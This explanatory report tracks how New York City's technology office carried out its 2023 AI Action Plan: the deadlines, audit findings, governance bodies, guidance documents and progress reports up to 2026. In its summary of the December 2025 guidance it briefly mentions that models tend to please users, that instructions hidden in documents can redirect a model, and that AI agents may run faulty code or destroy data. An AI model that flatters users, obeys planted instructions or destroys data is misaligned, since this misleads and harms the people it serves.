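# How New York City carried out its 2023 AI Action Plan

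## What the plan promised in October 2023

*The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023) lists 37 actions the city government promised to take to govern its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) wrote the plan and is responsible for carrying it out. Mayor Eric Adams and Matthew Fraser, the Chief Technology Officer (CTO) who then headed OTI, released it on 16 October 2023. Zohran Mamdani has been mayor since January 2026, and his CTO is Lisa Gelobter.

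By October 2023, city agencies had been using AI for years, including in sensitive areas such as child protection. The Administration for Children's Services carries out about 50,000 child abuse investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review. Since May 2018, it has used a machine-learning model to help choose which ones. The model ranks open cases by the estimated likelihood of severe harm to a child over the next 24 months. Investigators do not see the scores, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). But if the ranking is poor, overall or for some kinds of family, the extra reviews go to the wrong cases, so someone in government needs to be able to detect such errors.

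### OTI and the arrangements before it

Adams created OTI on 19 January 2022 through *Executive Order 3* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2022). The order renamed the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications, moved the city's cybersecurity, data analytics and privacy offices into it, and placed it under a CTO appointed by the mayor. The old department still exists in law. The City Charter, as reproduced by American Legal Publishing, provides for a department under the former name, and the order keeps that name for court documents and contracts.

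Adams gave OTI "authority and oversight" over information technology, security, privacy and telecommunications across the city. He used softer language for algorithms, telling OTI to "guide" agencies in developing, using and assessing them. He also told agencies to cooperate with OTI's policies and allowed the CTO to set up any oversight committees the work needed. That power was broad enough to cover the AI Steering Committee that followed.

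In the same order, Adams abolished the post of algorithms management and policy officer. His predecessor, Bill de Blasio, had created it in November 2019 through *Executive Order No. 50* (2019), after a task force called for a permanent structure to manage automated decision systems. The officer was to set principles for agencies, design a way to assess tools by their possible harm, write policies on fair use, run agency reporting, and establish a citywide procedure for investigating complaints from people harmed by a tool. A steering committee of senior officials was to meet quarterly. A separate seven-member advisory committee, with three members chosen by the Speaker of the City Council, was to hold at least one public meeting a year.

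OTI would promise much of this again four years later. According to *State comptroller*, a City & State news report on the state audit of early 2023, the city produced a framework for reporting algorithmic tools in the 25 months that de Blasio's order was in force, but did not produce the fair-use policies or the complaints mechanism.

Reporting outlived the officer because the Council had put it into law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022), which the Council passed in December 2021 and which took effect the following month without the mayor's signature, covers any "algorithmic tool". OTI breaks the legal definition into three tests, all of which a tool must meet:

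- it uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis;
- it makes decisions, or helps to make them, about and in implementing policies;
- those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

The law does not cover spreadsheets, spellcheckers or tools used only for internal business. By 31 December each year, every agency must list the tools it used in the previous calendar year, with each tool's purpose, its data and their source, how the agency uses the results, any vendor's role, and the start date if known. A central office, now OTI, compiles the lists for the mayor and the Speaker by 31 March. Agencies may withhold information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an investigation. The law requires disclosure but does not require anyone to test a tool, approve it or stop using it.

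OTI also inherited *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the NYC Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer issued in October 2021 under de Blasio's CTO, John Paul Farmer. The Strategy covered the city's whole AI "ecosystem", including startups, universities, jobs and private companies' conduct as well as government. The city reserved the right to postpone, cancel or amend it at any time. OTI presented its own plan as building on the Strategy, adapted its definition of AI and drew on the more than fifty interviews behind it. In practice, though, OTI reported its progress against the Action Plan.

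### The state audit of February 2023

Eight months before the plan appeared, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of how the city governed AI. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). That period included the algorithms officer's whole tenure and OTI's first ten months. The auditors looked at the police department, Children's Services, the Department of Buildings and the Department of Education.

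The auditors concluded overall that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report certain uses each year, but the auditors wrote, in a line quoted by VICE, that "there are no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI." None of the four agencies had a formal inventory of its AI tools or a formal policy on what the tools were for or what results they should produce.

Of the agencies audited, Children's Services came out best. According to The Forum's *State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Programs*, it had removed some racial and ethnic data from its severe-harm model and had internal guidelines specific to AI. The police department said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated its facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation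 or decided what level of accuracy they would accept. The Department of Education required no assessment of its AI tools, which included software that analyses recordings of classroom talk. The Department of Buildings replied that it used no AI and so had nothing to govern. But it let the private inspectors who examine building facades use AI to spot defects and did not ask them to report it, so it did not know which tools they used.

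Public reporting was also incomplete. According to City & State, agencies told the city about 23 tools in 2020, but the city published only 16. The Department of Probation had declared tools that never appeared in the public list, and the Department of Education had left out Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personal lesson plans. Pilot projects could go undisclosed. These gaps matter for the plan because a risk review can cover only listed tools.

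The auditors made three recommendations to OTI. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, summarises them as adopting a unified AI framework, identifying gaps in AI policy, and implementing policies to create an effective governance structure. To identify the gaps, OTI was to review the unfinished work of the officer whose post had been abolished. The governance structure was to include an assessment of each tool's risk. In August 2026 the auditors' office judged all three recommendations only partially implemented. City Hall had responded in 2023 that the audit mostly concerned the previous administration and that bringing the technology offices together under OTI had put the city in a strong position. By then, OTI was advertising for a director of AI and machine learning to lead work on a comprehensive strategy.

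### Seven initiatives

OTI did not mention the audit in the plan, but it consulted 18 agencies, including all four that had been audited, and ten outside organisations. It grouped the 37 actions under seven initiatives and numbered them by initiative, so action 1.6 is the sixth action of the first initiative.

1. OTI would build a governance framework, with an internal steering committee, guiding principles, written guidance and policies, fuller public reporting, a process for reviewing the risks of projects, and monitoring of tools already in use.
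2. It would bring outside experts into an advisory network and exchange information with other governments.
3. The public would get listening sessions, a website and a chance to comment on some of the later actions.
4. City staff would get learning resources on AI, after a survey of agency executives had shown which skills were most needed.
5. Agencies with AI projects would have OTI's help in building, running and reusing them, and a clear division of roles between themselves and OTI.
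6. Agencies buying AI would have a directory of tools that the city had already procured and, later, contract standards or guidance.
7. OTI would keep the plan up to date and publish a progress report every year.

The plan covered only the city government's own use of AI. OTI left private companies' use of AI, and AI's effects on jobs and the economy, to other agencies. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for instance, enforces a 2021 law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Work on the quality of city data was also under way elsewhere.

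Within government, however, the plan covered a wide range of tools. OTI defined AI as "an umbrella term without precise boundaries" and included methods as ordinary as statistical regression. It also warned that "AI" and "algorithmic tool" are not synonyms. A chatbot that staff use to draft internal memos is AI under the plan, but would normally fall outside Local Law 35 because it isn't used to make decisions about the public.

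The plan's 37 actions omit one duty from 2019, the procedure for investigating complaints. The auditors had pointed out only months earlier that this procedure was missing. Listening sessions and a website let residents speak about AI in general, but these are of limited use to someone who thinks they lost a benefit because of a particular tool. In 2025, the Council required a complaints process in the law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The plan also did not restore the Speaker's right to choose some of the outside advisers. Instead, OTI forms the advisory network.

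### "Initiate" and "complete"

Most actions have one of two kinds of deadline. OTI must finish an action marked "Complete within 6 months" in that time, but only has to start one marked "Initiate within 6 months, then ongoing". OTI set no test for what counts as starting, so a first meeting might be enough. Three other actions are marked "ongoing" and have no date.

Counting from the date of publication, the deadlines fall as follows.

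| Deadline | Actions to finish | Actions to start |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (3 months) | 1.1 steering committee; 1.2 principles and definitions; 1.3 preliminary guidance on generative AI; 2.1 agenda for outside engagement | 2.2 advisory network |
| April 2024 (6 months) | 1.4 typology of AI projects; 3.1 public listening sessions; 4.1 information sharing between agencies | 1.5 expanded public reporting; 3.2 plans for public input |
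| July 2024 (9 months) | 5.1 analysis of in-house development; 6.1 survey of agencies' contracting needs | 3.3 public education; 7.1 process for refreshing the plan |
| October 2024 (12 months) | 3.4 guidance on public engagement; 3.5 public website; 4.2 skills survey; 4.3 review of learning resources; 4.5 study of short-term outside talent; 5.3 roles of OTI and agencies; 6.2 directory of procured tools | 1.6 risk assessment and project review; 2.3 use of the advisory network; 2.4 outside partnerships; 2.5 exchange with other governments; 4.4 first staff learning resources; 5.2 example project lifecycles; 6.3 support for pilots; 7.2 annual progress report |
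| April 2025 (18 months) | none | 1.7 policies and guidance documents; 4.7 AI skills in job descriptions |
| October 2025 (24 months) | 6.4 procurement standards, terms or guidance | 1.8 monitoring of tools in operation; 6.5 new shared contracts |
| No date ("ongoing") | none | 4.6 tracking of new tools; 5.4 reuse of in-house projects; 5.5 implementation support |

The plan had 16 actions to finish within 12 months, 13 to start within 12 months, and eight that would come later or had no date. The first two groups make up the 29 actions that City Hall said the city would start or complete in the first year (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). Alex Foard, OTI's executive director of research and collaboration, gave the Council the same target in testimony a year later (transcribed in citymeetings.nyc,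 *Overview and development of the AI Action Plan*, 2024).

The figure of 29 is accurate, but it counts a finished website the same as a barely begun risk process. Only 17 of the 37 actions have a completion date, the 16 due in the first year plus the procurement standards. The plan set no date for finishing the other 20, so OTI could be late only in starting them. Several of the 17 are studies: a skills survey, a review of learning resources, and an analysis of when to build rather than buy. OTI could complete these without changing how any agency used AI.

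The actions closest to what the auditors had asked for have deadlines only for starting the work. OTI undertook to "begin to develop" the risk assessment and project review by October 2024. It had until April 2025, more than two years after the audit, to start on its initial set of policies, and until October 2025 to start monitoring tools in operation. OTI left this work open-ended because the technology and the best practice for governing it were changing fast, so any rules would need constant revision. That is a fair reason not to declare a risk process finished for good, but a weaker one for not setting a date for a first version. OTI did intend to make a first version, as action 1.6 refers to a "preliminary assessment model" that it would later update.

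### Whether the law required any of it

OTI seems to have had no legal duty to carry out the plan itself. Executive Order 3, which Adams signed about 21 months before the plan appeared, does not mention an AI plan or deadlines for one. Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their tools each year regardless of the plan, but it does not cover the fuller reporting in action 1.5 or the other actions. In the plan, OTI cited no statute that required it to act. The 37 actions were mayoral policy commitments, and OTI's main check on itself was the annual progress report.

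At a City Council hearing in October 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked what would make agencies comply with the plan. Foard replied that there was no single enforcement mechanism because the plan covered such a range of activities, according to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024).

OTI's authority over algorithms also depends in part on Executive Order 3, which a mayor can withdraw, as Adams had withdrawn de Blasio's order. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order 01* (2026), which Mamdani issued on his first day in office, revoked every executive order issued on or after 26 September 2024 and kept the earlier ones that were still in effect. Executive Order 3 predates that cutoff, so it remained in force, and in March 2026 OTI was still citing it as the basis for its work on algorithmic tools.

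## The steering committee, the advisory network and the first guidance, from March 2024

On 7 March 2024 OTI announced a committee of agency officials and a network of outside advisers. It also published a set of principles and definitions, and guidance for staff on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The committee, the principles and the guidance were due in mid-January, so they came about seven weeks late. That short delay matters less than the fact that none of the four gave OTI a new power to stop an agency from using a tool.

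### The AI Steering Committee

In the plan, OTI promised a committee that would provide "input toward and oversight of AI activities." A charter would set its scope, its membership and how it would deal with city AI projects. OTI also committed to consult or work with the committee on five later actions: the agenda for outside engagement, the plans for public input, the skills survey, the staff learning resources and the first set of policies.

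OTI announced a committee of 23 representatives from 16 agencies, chaired by Fraser, the CTO. According to Government Technology, members were to give OTI examples of uses and risks, help work out best practices for developing and buying tools, and create a framework for managing risk. StateScoop's *NYC tech office convenes new groups for AI 'action plan'* adds that they were to identify what was keeping agencies from adopting AI.

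Fraser answered questions about the committee at the City Council the next day, in an exchange transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *How does the steering committee operate*. The committee sits under the CTO and has no money of its own, so OTI's strategic initiatives division covers any support it needs. The city had not asked the state for money for the plan either. Fraser said it first needed "a tangible initiative" to ask for. Fraser also told the Council that every agency had a representative, which conflicts with the announcement's count of 16 agencies. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) also gives 16.

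At the New York City Council's oversight hearing on 28 October 2024, Council Member Gutiérrez asked whether confidential agency information might reach the outside advisers. Foard replied that neither the network nor the committee "deals directly with specific agency tools", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Privacy concerns and information sharing in AI governance groups*. Agencies can describe their AI priorities at the committee's quarterly meetings, but members do not review individual tools. According to OTI's 2024 progress report, members use the meetings to go over OTI's progress on the plan, discuss news in AI governance and share advice on building and buying AI products.

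This is much less than oversight of AI activities. The committee could discuss how agencies should test models like the one that ranks cases at Children's Services, but it would not examine whether those rankings are wrong for some kinds of families. It does review OTI's own progress, and the head of OTI chairs it. There is a practical case for this arrangement, since 23 officials who meet four times a year could hardly check every tool in the city, and they may discuss their problems more freely if nobody is judging them. But someone else then has to check the tools, and in October 2024 OTI was still developing the risk-review process meant for that.

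No charter, list of member agencies or minutes for the steering committee appears to be public. The closest thing to a member list is the set of officials who welcomed the announcement. *NYC Forges Ahead with Groundbreaking AI Governance Plan* (Werner, 2024) mentions the heads of the police, education, transportation, health, housing, finance, immigrant affairs and administrative services agencies, along with the city's chief lawyer and chief procurement officer. But a quotation in a press release doesn't prove that an agency has a seat on the committee. Without a charter or minutes, outsiders can't tell whether OTI ever gave the committee a formal role in AI projects or what the committee recommended.

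OTI itself has consistently described the committee as an advisory body. It told Route Fifty (2024) in an interview that the committee was "helping to advise on policymaking." A year later, OTI reported in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) that it was still convening the committee to hear about agencies' needs and concerns.

### From the AI Special Interest Group to the AI Collaborative

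Agencies show one another their projects in a different group, the AI Special Interest Group. In the plan, OTI had suggested a "community of practice" as one way for agencies to share what they knew about AI. By October 2024 it was running the Special Interest Group, which brought together a wider range of agency technology leaders than the steering committee. According to the 2024 progress report, the group also met quarterly, to discuss AI news and look at agency projects that might interest technologists elsewhere in the city.

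In 2025 OTI replaced it with the AI Collaborative, which is open to people in other roles as well as technologists. The change makes sense because many of the questions an AI tool raises are not technical. A lawyer may see that a tool affects someone's right to a benefit, and a caseworker may know that the data behind it are unreliable. Still, a showcase is a weak check on a tool. Agencies are likely to present the projects they are proud of, and nothing OTI has published suggests that the audience can delay a project.

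### The AI Advisory Network

The outside advisers were meant to supply what city staff lacked. In the plan, OTI said the network would include people from, for example, universities, industry, civil society, community organisations and organised labour. Government Technology named six members in March 2024:

- Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence;
- Marjorie Velázquez, vice president of policy at Tech:NYC;
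- Elizabeth Watkins, a research scientist at Intel Labs;
- Clifford Stein, interim director of Columbia University's Data Science Institute;
- Stefaan Verhulst, founder of The GovLab and The Data Tank;
- Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research.

The Columbia Data Science Institute confirmed that Stein and Wing would serve. OTI had already consulted three of these institutions, Tech:NYC, The GovLab and the Data Science Institute, when it wrote the plan.

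Foard told the Council that the network had "a little over a dozen" members by October 2024, so the six names account for roughly half of it. Foard said some members were nominated and OTI approached others whose expertise it already knew about, according to citymeetings.nyc's transcript, *Creation and function of the AI advisory network*. Anyone can nominate a person through a form on OTI's website. OTI chooses the members, and there is no cap on their number.

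It is hard to check whether the city kept the plan's promise about labour and community groups. According to Government Technology, the network draws on labour, industry, universities and civic organisations. But none of the six named members comes from a union or a neighbourhood organisation, and in its 2024 progress report OTI described the members as experts from industry, academia and "civic society", without mentioning labour. A union representative may be among the unnamed members. If there is none, the network lacks the people best placed to say how a tool changes a caseworker's or clerk's work. OTI has since told agencies, in its revised guidance on generative AI, to take such effects seriously.

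Members have commented on draft policies, advised on how to test AI models and offered views on sustainable AI development, according to the 2024 progress report. By late October 2024, the whole network had met only once, that summer, and OTI hoped it would meet again before the end of the year. Otherwise, OTI consulted members individually when it wanted their particular expertise. It had not yet formally brought the network and the steering committee together. In the 2025 progress report, OTI described the consultation as being on "ad hoc bases" and mentioned no full meeting.

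One-to-one consultation is useful because a specialist in testing language models can probably help more by marking up a draft than by attending a meeting on procurement. But advisers who never meet cannot easily object together, and the public does not learn what they said. The 2019 order, by contrast, had required a yearly public meeting.

The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) has published no advice from the advisory network, so there is no known case of a member's advice changing a policy. OTI has credited outsiders in two later documents, without connecting either contribution to the network. Its *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025) thanks Meg Young, of the research institute Data & Society, for input on the definition of public participation. Young was once a fellow at OTI, according to Data & Society. Two people from the Aspen Policy Academy helped write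 the revised generative AI guidance.

### The AI principles and definitions

Julia Stoyanovich directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, which OTI had consulted on the plan. In a comment reproduced in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*, Stoyanovich complained that five or six years after the city started, there was "no articulation of AI governance principles within the city government."

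OTI supplied them in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which took effect on 5 March 2024. There are five:

1. **Validity and reliability.** The city should check that a tool suits its task and rests on appropriate data, and keep checking as conditions change.
2. **Social responsibility.** Agencies should seek fair results, for instance by examining training data for bias or keeping a person involved in decisions. The city should also consider the financial and environmental costs.
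3. **Information privacy.** Agencies must go on obeying the city's Identifying Information Law, which governs data that could identify or locate a person.
4. **Cybersecurity.** The city should build security into AI systems from the start.
5. **Trust and transparency.** Agencies should consider whether to consult the public, explain their use of AI or offer a human alternative.

The "must" under privacy restates an existing law. Otherwise, OTI "encourages agencies to consider" the principles but does not require agencies to follow them. OTI said it would build the principles into later policies, and it organised its revised generative AI guidance around them.

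The definitions may have more practical effect. OTI defined 21 terms and replaced the plan's definition of AI with one from a 2020 federal law, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Most of what the plan covered probably still fits, but the new definition does not mention statistical regression, so staff must decide for themselves whether an ordinary statistical model counts.

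OTI wrote one definition itself, to help agencies comply with Local Law 35. It covers the law's phrase "materially impact", which an agency could otherwise read narrowly to leave tools off its annual list. Under OTI's definition, a tool has a material impact if it has an identifiable effect of any one of three kinds:

- it limits or suspends rights or liberties;
- it determines who can get benefits or services, or what kind and how much;
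- it changes the risk of harm to a person or group.

The Children's Services model shows why the last of these is useful. The model affects which children's cases get a second look, so it changes the risk of harm if the extra reviews work, even though it doesn't take away anyone's rights or set anyone's benefits.

In its December 2025 guidance on public participation, OTI added a fourth kind of effect: producing or editing information that the city gives to the public. A chatbot that answers questions about city services could easily have failed to meet the first three tests, but it clearly meets the new one. OTI tells agencies to use the definition when they decide which projects most need public consultation. Such chatbots are reportable under Local Law 35 only if they meet that law's decision-making test.

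### The generative AI guidance of March 2024

The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) issued its *Preliminary Use Guidance* (2024) alongside the principles, for staff who were starting to try chatbots and similar tools at work. Its first instruction is to use such a tool only after the responsible officials in the staff member's agency have approved it. Depending on the tool, those officials might be the agency's lawyer, its contracting officer, or its heads of technology, security or privacy. OTI is not on the list, so two agencies could answer the same request differently.

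Most of the advice is sensible office practice. Staff should review AI-generated content before they share it or treat it as final, confirm it with an independent source, and check that any citations are real and correctly used. Where nobody can review each answer in time, as with a chatbot, the agency should regularly assess their quality. Agencies should "always label" AI content, even after staff have edited it. Staff should report suspected security incidents to the city's security centre at once, and unauthorised disclosures of personal information to their privacy officer.

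Nearly all of these instructions use the word "should", and the firm duties come from other rules. An agency must follow the privacy law and the city's cybersecurity policies whether or not AI is involved, and it must include a generative AI tool in its annual list if the tool meets the test in Local Law 35. OTI also reminded staff that the state's freedom of information law may cover what they type into a chatbot. OTI set no penalty for ignoring the advice and no procedure for checking whether anyone follows it.

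### The revised guidance of December 2025

OTI promised in October 2024 to update the guidance within a year, and in October 2025 it said publication was imminent. Version 2.0, OTI's *NYC Use Guidance*, is dated 30 December 2025, two days before Mamdani became mayor. OTI had also listed an update to the principles among its achievements for the year, but the new guidance still cites the original principles from March 2024.

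The revision is much longer. For each of the five principles, OTI gives questions to ask, the reasons behind them, recommended steps and short examples of good and bad practice. The revision also covers weaknesses of generative AI that the first version left out, such as models' tendency to please the user and the risk that instructions hidden in a document can make a model behave in unintended ways. OTI also warns that the time spent checking a model's output may cancel out the time saved by using it.

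| Subject | March 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Consult the agency's security officer before using a tool | Staff must use approved, city-managed accounts |
| Human review | Staff should review all AI content before sharing it | Staff should check outputs, with expert review "where relevant" |
| Disclosure | Always label AI content, even after editing | Disclose when AI generated or helped with content |
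| Effects on workers | Not covered | Involve workers in the decision to adopt a tool, train them, and tell them about new data collection |
| Energy use | Not covered | Weigh it against the benefits, and consider smaller models or no AI at all |
| AI agents, which can act through other software | Not covered | Warns that they may run faulty code or destroy data |

The wording is firmest on cybersecurity, the only part that lists its recommended steps under the heading "What you must do". Staff must use approved accounts, never personal ones, and make sure that those accounts meet their agency's rules on passwords, logging and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Here too, the binding rules are in other policies. One of them, a January 2025 policy on the security of AI systems, is on an internal city website, and OTI describes it as available to city personnel,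 so the public guidance alone doesn't show everything that staff must do.

The new wording on human review is a little looser than the old. In 2024 OTI asked staff to review any AI content before it went out. The revised version gives more detail on how to check, but lets staff decide more freely how much checking a task needs. That may be more realistic for an agency that uses AI in hundreds of small ways, though it also gives hurried employees an excuse to check too little.

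In one of OTI's examples of good practice, an employee uses generative AI to draft a summary of the notes from a public meeting. Staff then revise the draft and confirm its contents, including every date and number, before releasing it.

Suppose an employee wants to use AI to summarize notes from a meeting about a new bus lane, and the notes record that 14 residents spoke against it. The employee first needs an approved account. If the notes include the speakers' names and addresses, the agency's privacy officer has to approve the use, and the employee should remove whatever the summary doesn't need. The model then produces a draft with the number of opponents as 40. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so someone has to compare the draft with the notes to catch and correct the mistake. The agency should then tell readers that AI helped write the summary.

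Now suppose nobody compares the two, and the agency publishes the figure of 40. The employee has ignored OTI's advice and misinformed the public, but has probably broken no rule unless the agency has a stricter policy of its own. Pasting the notes into a free chatbot through a personal account would have been a violation, even if every number in the summary was right.

The reporting requirement is less clear. In one example, OTI marks it as "required" for staff to report a generative AI summarisation tool in the annual Local Law 35 list. The bus-lane summary is information for the public, so it meets OTI's widened definition of material impact. But the law applies only if the tool also helps the city to make decisions, so the agency has to judge how the summary is used. It has good reason to report the tool if officials use the summary to decide whether to build the bus lane, but the law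 may not cover the tool if they only post the summary on a website.

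## What the progress reports show as completed, delayed or redefined, 2024 to 2026

OTI published progress reports on the plan's first two anniversaries, 16 October 2024 and 16 October 2025. As of early December 2026, no third report appears to be public. At the end of each report, OTI labels each of the 37 actions as complete, in progress or to come. The totals for each initiative are as follows.

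| Initiative | Complete, 2024 | In progress, 2024 | To come, 2024 | Complete, 2025 | In progress, 2025 | To come, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance framework | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Outside relationships | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Public engagement | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Staff knowledge and skills | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Support for AI projects | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
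| 6. Procurement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7. Updating and reporting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **8** | **5** | **27** | **8** | **2** |

OTI said in its 2025 progress report that it had "initiated or completed" 35 of the 37 actions. That count is accurate, but it makes the plan sound 95 per cent done, when OTI had completed 27 actions, or 73 per cent. The eight still in progress include the risk-review process, the directory of AI tools and the contract standards, which are among the actions most likely to change how an agency chooses or runs a tool.

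### Three totals for the first year

OTI's figures for the first year differ. In the text of its 2024 progress report, OTI said it had initiated or completed 30 actions, but the report's labels show 24 complete and eight in progress, a total of 32. Twelve days later, Foard told the City Council that the number was 31, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Key accomplishments of the AI Action Plan*. Fraser gave the same figure in testimony on 10 March 2025, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Progress on the NYC AI Action Plan*.

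OTI might have started one more action between the report and the hearing, which would explain the 31 but not why 30 and 32 both appear in the same document. Outsiders can check only the 32, because OTI did not list the actions behind the 30 or the 31.

The discrepancy is small, and all three totals are above the 29 that City Hall had promised. A bigger problem is that "started or completed" is easily shortened to "completed". Later in the October 2024 hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of OTI's completed activities and future plans*, Foard said, "We're up to 31 out of the 37 that we've completed." This was probably a slip, since he had used the accurate phrase earlier that day, and he added that some of the "bigger ticket items" were still to come in the second year. But taken literally, his answer meant that six actions were left to finish, when there were 13.

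### The first-year deadlines

The plan's original deadlines are a stricter test. Of the 29 actions due in the first year, 13 only had to be started, and OTI had started all of them by the anniversary. The other 16 had to be finished, and OTI marked 12 of them complete. OTI therefore met 25 of its 29 first-year deadlines. Foard told the Council that OTI had exceeded its goal, which is true only if started actions count as finished.

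Four actions missed their first-year completion dates, and a fifth missed its date in October 2025.

| Action | Original date to finish | Status in October 2024 | Status in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 guidance on public engagement | October 2024 | In progress | In progress |
| 4.5 study of short-term outside talent | October 2024 | In progress | Complete |
| 5.3 roles of OTI and agencies | October 2024 | In progress | In progress |
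| 6.2 directory of procured tools | October 2024 | In progress, with the deadline changed to "initiate" | In progress |
| 6.4 procurement standards | October 2025 | To come | In progress, with the deadline changed to "initiate" |

OTI announced and explained the changes to 6.2 and 6.4. It did not acknowledge or explain the delays to the other three. The status tables leave out the deadlines, so readers have to compare them with OTI's original plan to notice the delays.

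The two changes also make the record look better. The plan set completion dates for 17 actions, and OTI had completed 13 of them by October 2025. Moving actions 6.2 and 6.4 to the group that only has to be started changes the result from 13 of 17 to 13 of 15.

Some of the 12 actions that OTI finished in the first year were also late. The steering committee, the principles and the first generative AI guidance were about seven weeks late. The public listening sessions were due by April 2024, but Foard told the Council in October that OTI had held three of them "this summer". These short delays matter little for a plan meant to last years.

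What OTI means by "complete" is less clear. The plan described half of the 24 actions given that label in 2024 as ongoing, with no finishing date. For example, OTI marked action 7.2, publishing a progress report every year, as complete when it published the first one. OTI seems to use the label once it has done a first round of the work, though it doesn't define the term in either report.

OTI was similarly generous in marking action 1.7, the initial set of AI policies and guidance, complete in October 2024, six months before the deadline for starting it. By then OTI had published two AI policy documents, the principles and the generative AI guidance, which it had already counted as actions 1.2 and 1.3. Two documents may qualify as an "initial set", but OTI published no additional policy for action 1.7.

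### What moved in the second year

Five actions changed status between the two reports. OTI completed the actions on partnerships with outside organisations (2.4), short-term talent (4.5) and new shared contracts (6.5). It started those on the monitoring of tools in operation (1.8) and procurement standards (6.4).

In the plan, the titles of all three completed actions begin with the word "explore", so OTI could finish them without signing a partnership, bringing in an outside team or creating a contract. For the first action, OTI reported in 2025 policy research with New York University and The New School through Town+Gown, a consortium run by the city's Department of Design and Construction. It did not describe any outside team working on a city AI project or any new contract. OTI could legitimately have explored both options and decided against them, but it did not report a decision on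 either.

The tables are a poor measure of effort because they can overstate or understate the work done. They show three completions for the year, but OTI also drafted and piloted documents for its risk process, rewrote its generative AI guidance and prepared training material on basic AI literacy for all city staff. None of this changed an action's listed status, either because the action was still in progress or because OTI had marked it complete the year before.

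Initiative 5, support for agencies' AI projects, did not move at all. In October 2025 OTI still had the same one action complete, two in progress and two to come. The two that it had not begun are:

- **5.4, reuse of in-house projects.** OTI would help an agency to expand a tool that city staff had built, or pass it on to another agency, with a plan covering the skills and money needed.
- **5.5, implementation support.** Agencies would get continuing technical help, with project tracking and risk analysis where needed, and OTI would work out what staff and budget this required.

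Neither action has its own deadline, so OTI has never had to report either as late. But the plan lists both under "projects start within 1–2 years", and the two years ended on the day of the second report. OTI gave no reason for the wait. One likely cause is that it still had not settled action 5.3, which was to name who is responsible for each part of a project, from the first idea to the working tool. OTI can't easily offer support until it and the agencies agree on who does what. Money may also be a cause, since OTI warned in 2024 that agencies' AI work could face "shrinking budgets for innovation" and a lack of expert staff.

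In the 2025 report, OTI said it would work on both actions over the following 12 months. It also promised new guidance on machine translation and on automatic transcription and note-taking. City & State found in August 2026 that OTI had issued no new guidance on agencies' use of AI under the new Mamdani administration, so neither document had appeared with two months of the 12-month period left.

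### The directory and the contract standards

When an agency buys an AI tool, it may be able to inspect only what the vendor agrees to show. OTI warned in the plan that tools from outside vendors can be hard to explain. The two procurement actions it later redefined were meant to help agencies find out what the city had already bought and to set common terms for future purchases.

Action 6.2 was to create a directory, shared across agencies, of the AI products the city had already procured, with advice on using each one appropriately. An official looking for transcription software, for instance, could have checked whether another agency already had some and asked how well it worked. OTI was to finish the directory by 16 October 2024. On that day, it changed the wording of the deadline from "complete" to "initiate".

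OTI said the change reflected "an opportunity to critically analyze how agencies procure AI tools" and to learn from their experience. That analysis may be useful, but it is a weak reason to delay the list. OTI had already finished its survey of agencies' contracting needs, and the annual lists under Local Law 35 could have supplied the first entries. Those lists describe any vendor's role, although they leave out tools that don't affect the public.

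The directory was still in progress a year later. In August 2026, State Comptroller DiNapoli told City & State that the city still had no full list of the AI tools its agencies use. A finished directory would have provided only part of that list, because it would not have covered tools that agencies built themselves.

Action 6.4 may be the more serious loss. OTI was to write contract standards, terms or guidance that could cover a product's performance, fairness, privacy, security, environmental impact and explainability, with different versions for different levels of risk. Most of OTI's existing guidance is advice on what city staff "should" do, whereas a contract term can bind the vendor, for example by requiring it to hand over its test results or warn the agency before it changes the model.

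In an October 2024 interview, Route Fifty's *One year ago, New York City introduced a sweeping AI plan*, Foard described procurement as a way to reinforce the city's values. He told the Council the same month that procurement terms were one of the big items for the second year. By the end of that year, OTI had begun research and planning, and on the day of the deadline it again changed "complete" to "initiate".

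This time OTI said it wanted its work to stay "timely and as useful as possible" while the technology kept changing. That reason has some merit, since terms written in early 2024 might not have covered AI agents. But OTI handled the same problem in its generative AI guidance by publishing a first version and revising it, and could have done the same here.

The plan now has no date for giving agencies the directory or the standards. OTI had completed three of the five procurement actions by October 2025: the survey of needs, support for pilots, and the exploration of new contracts. Agencies can directly use only one of these, the support for pilots.

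### The public engagement guidance, from deadline to publication

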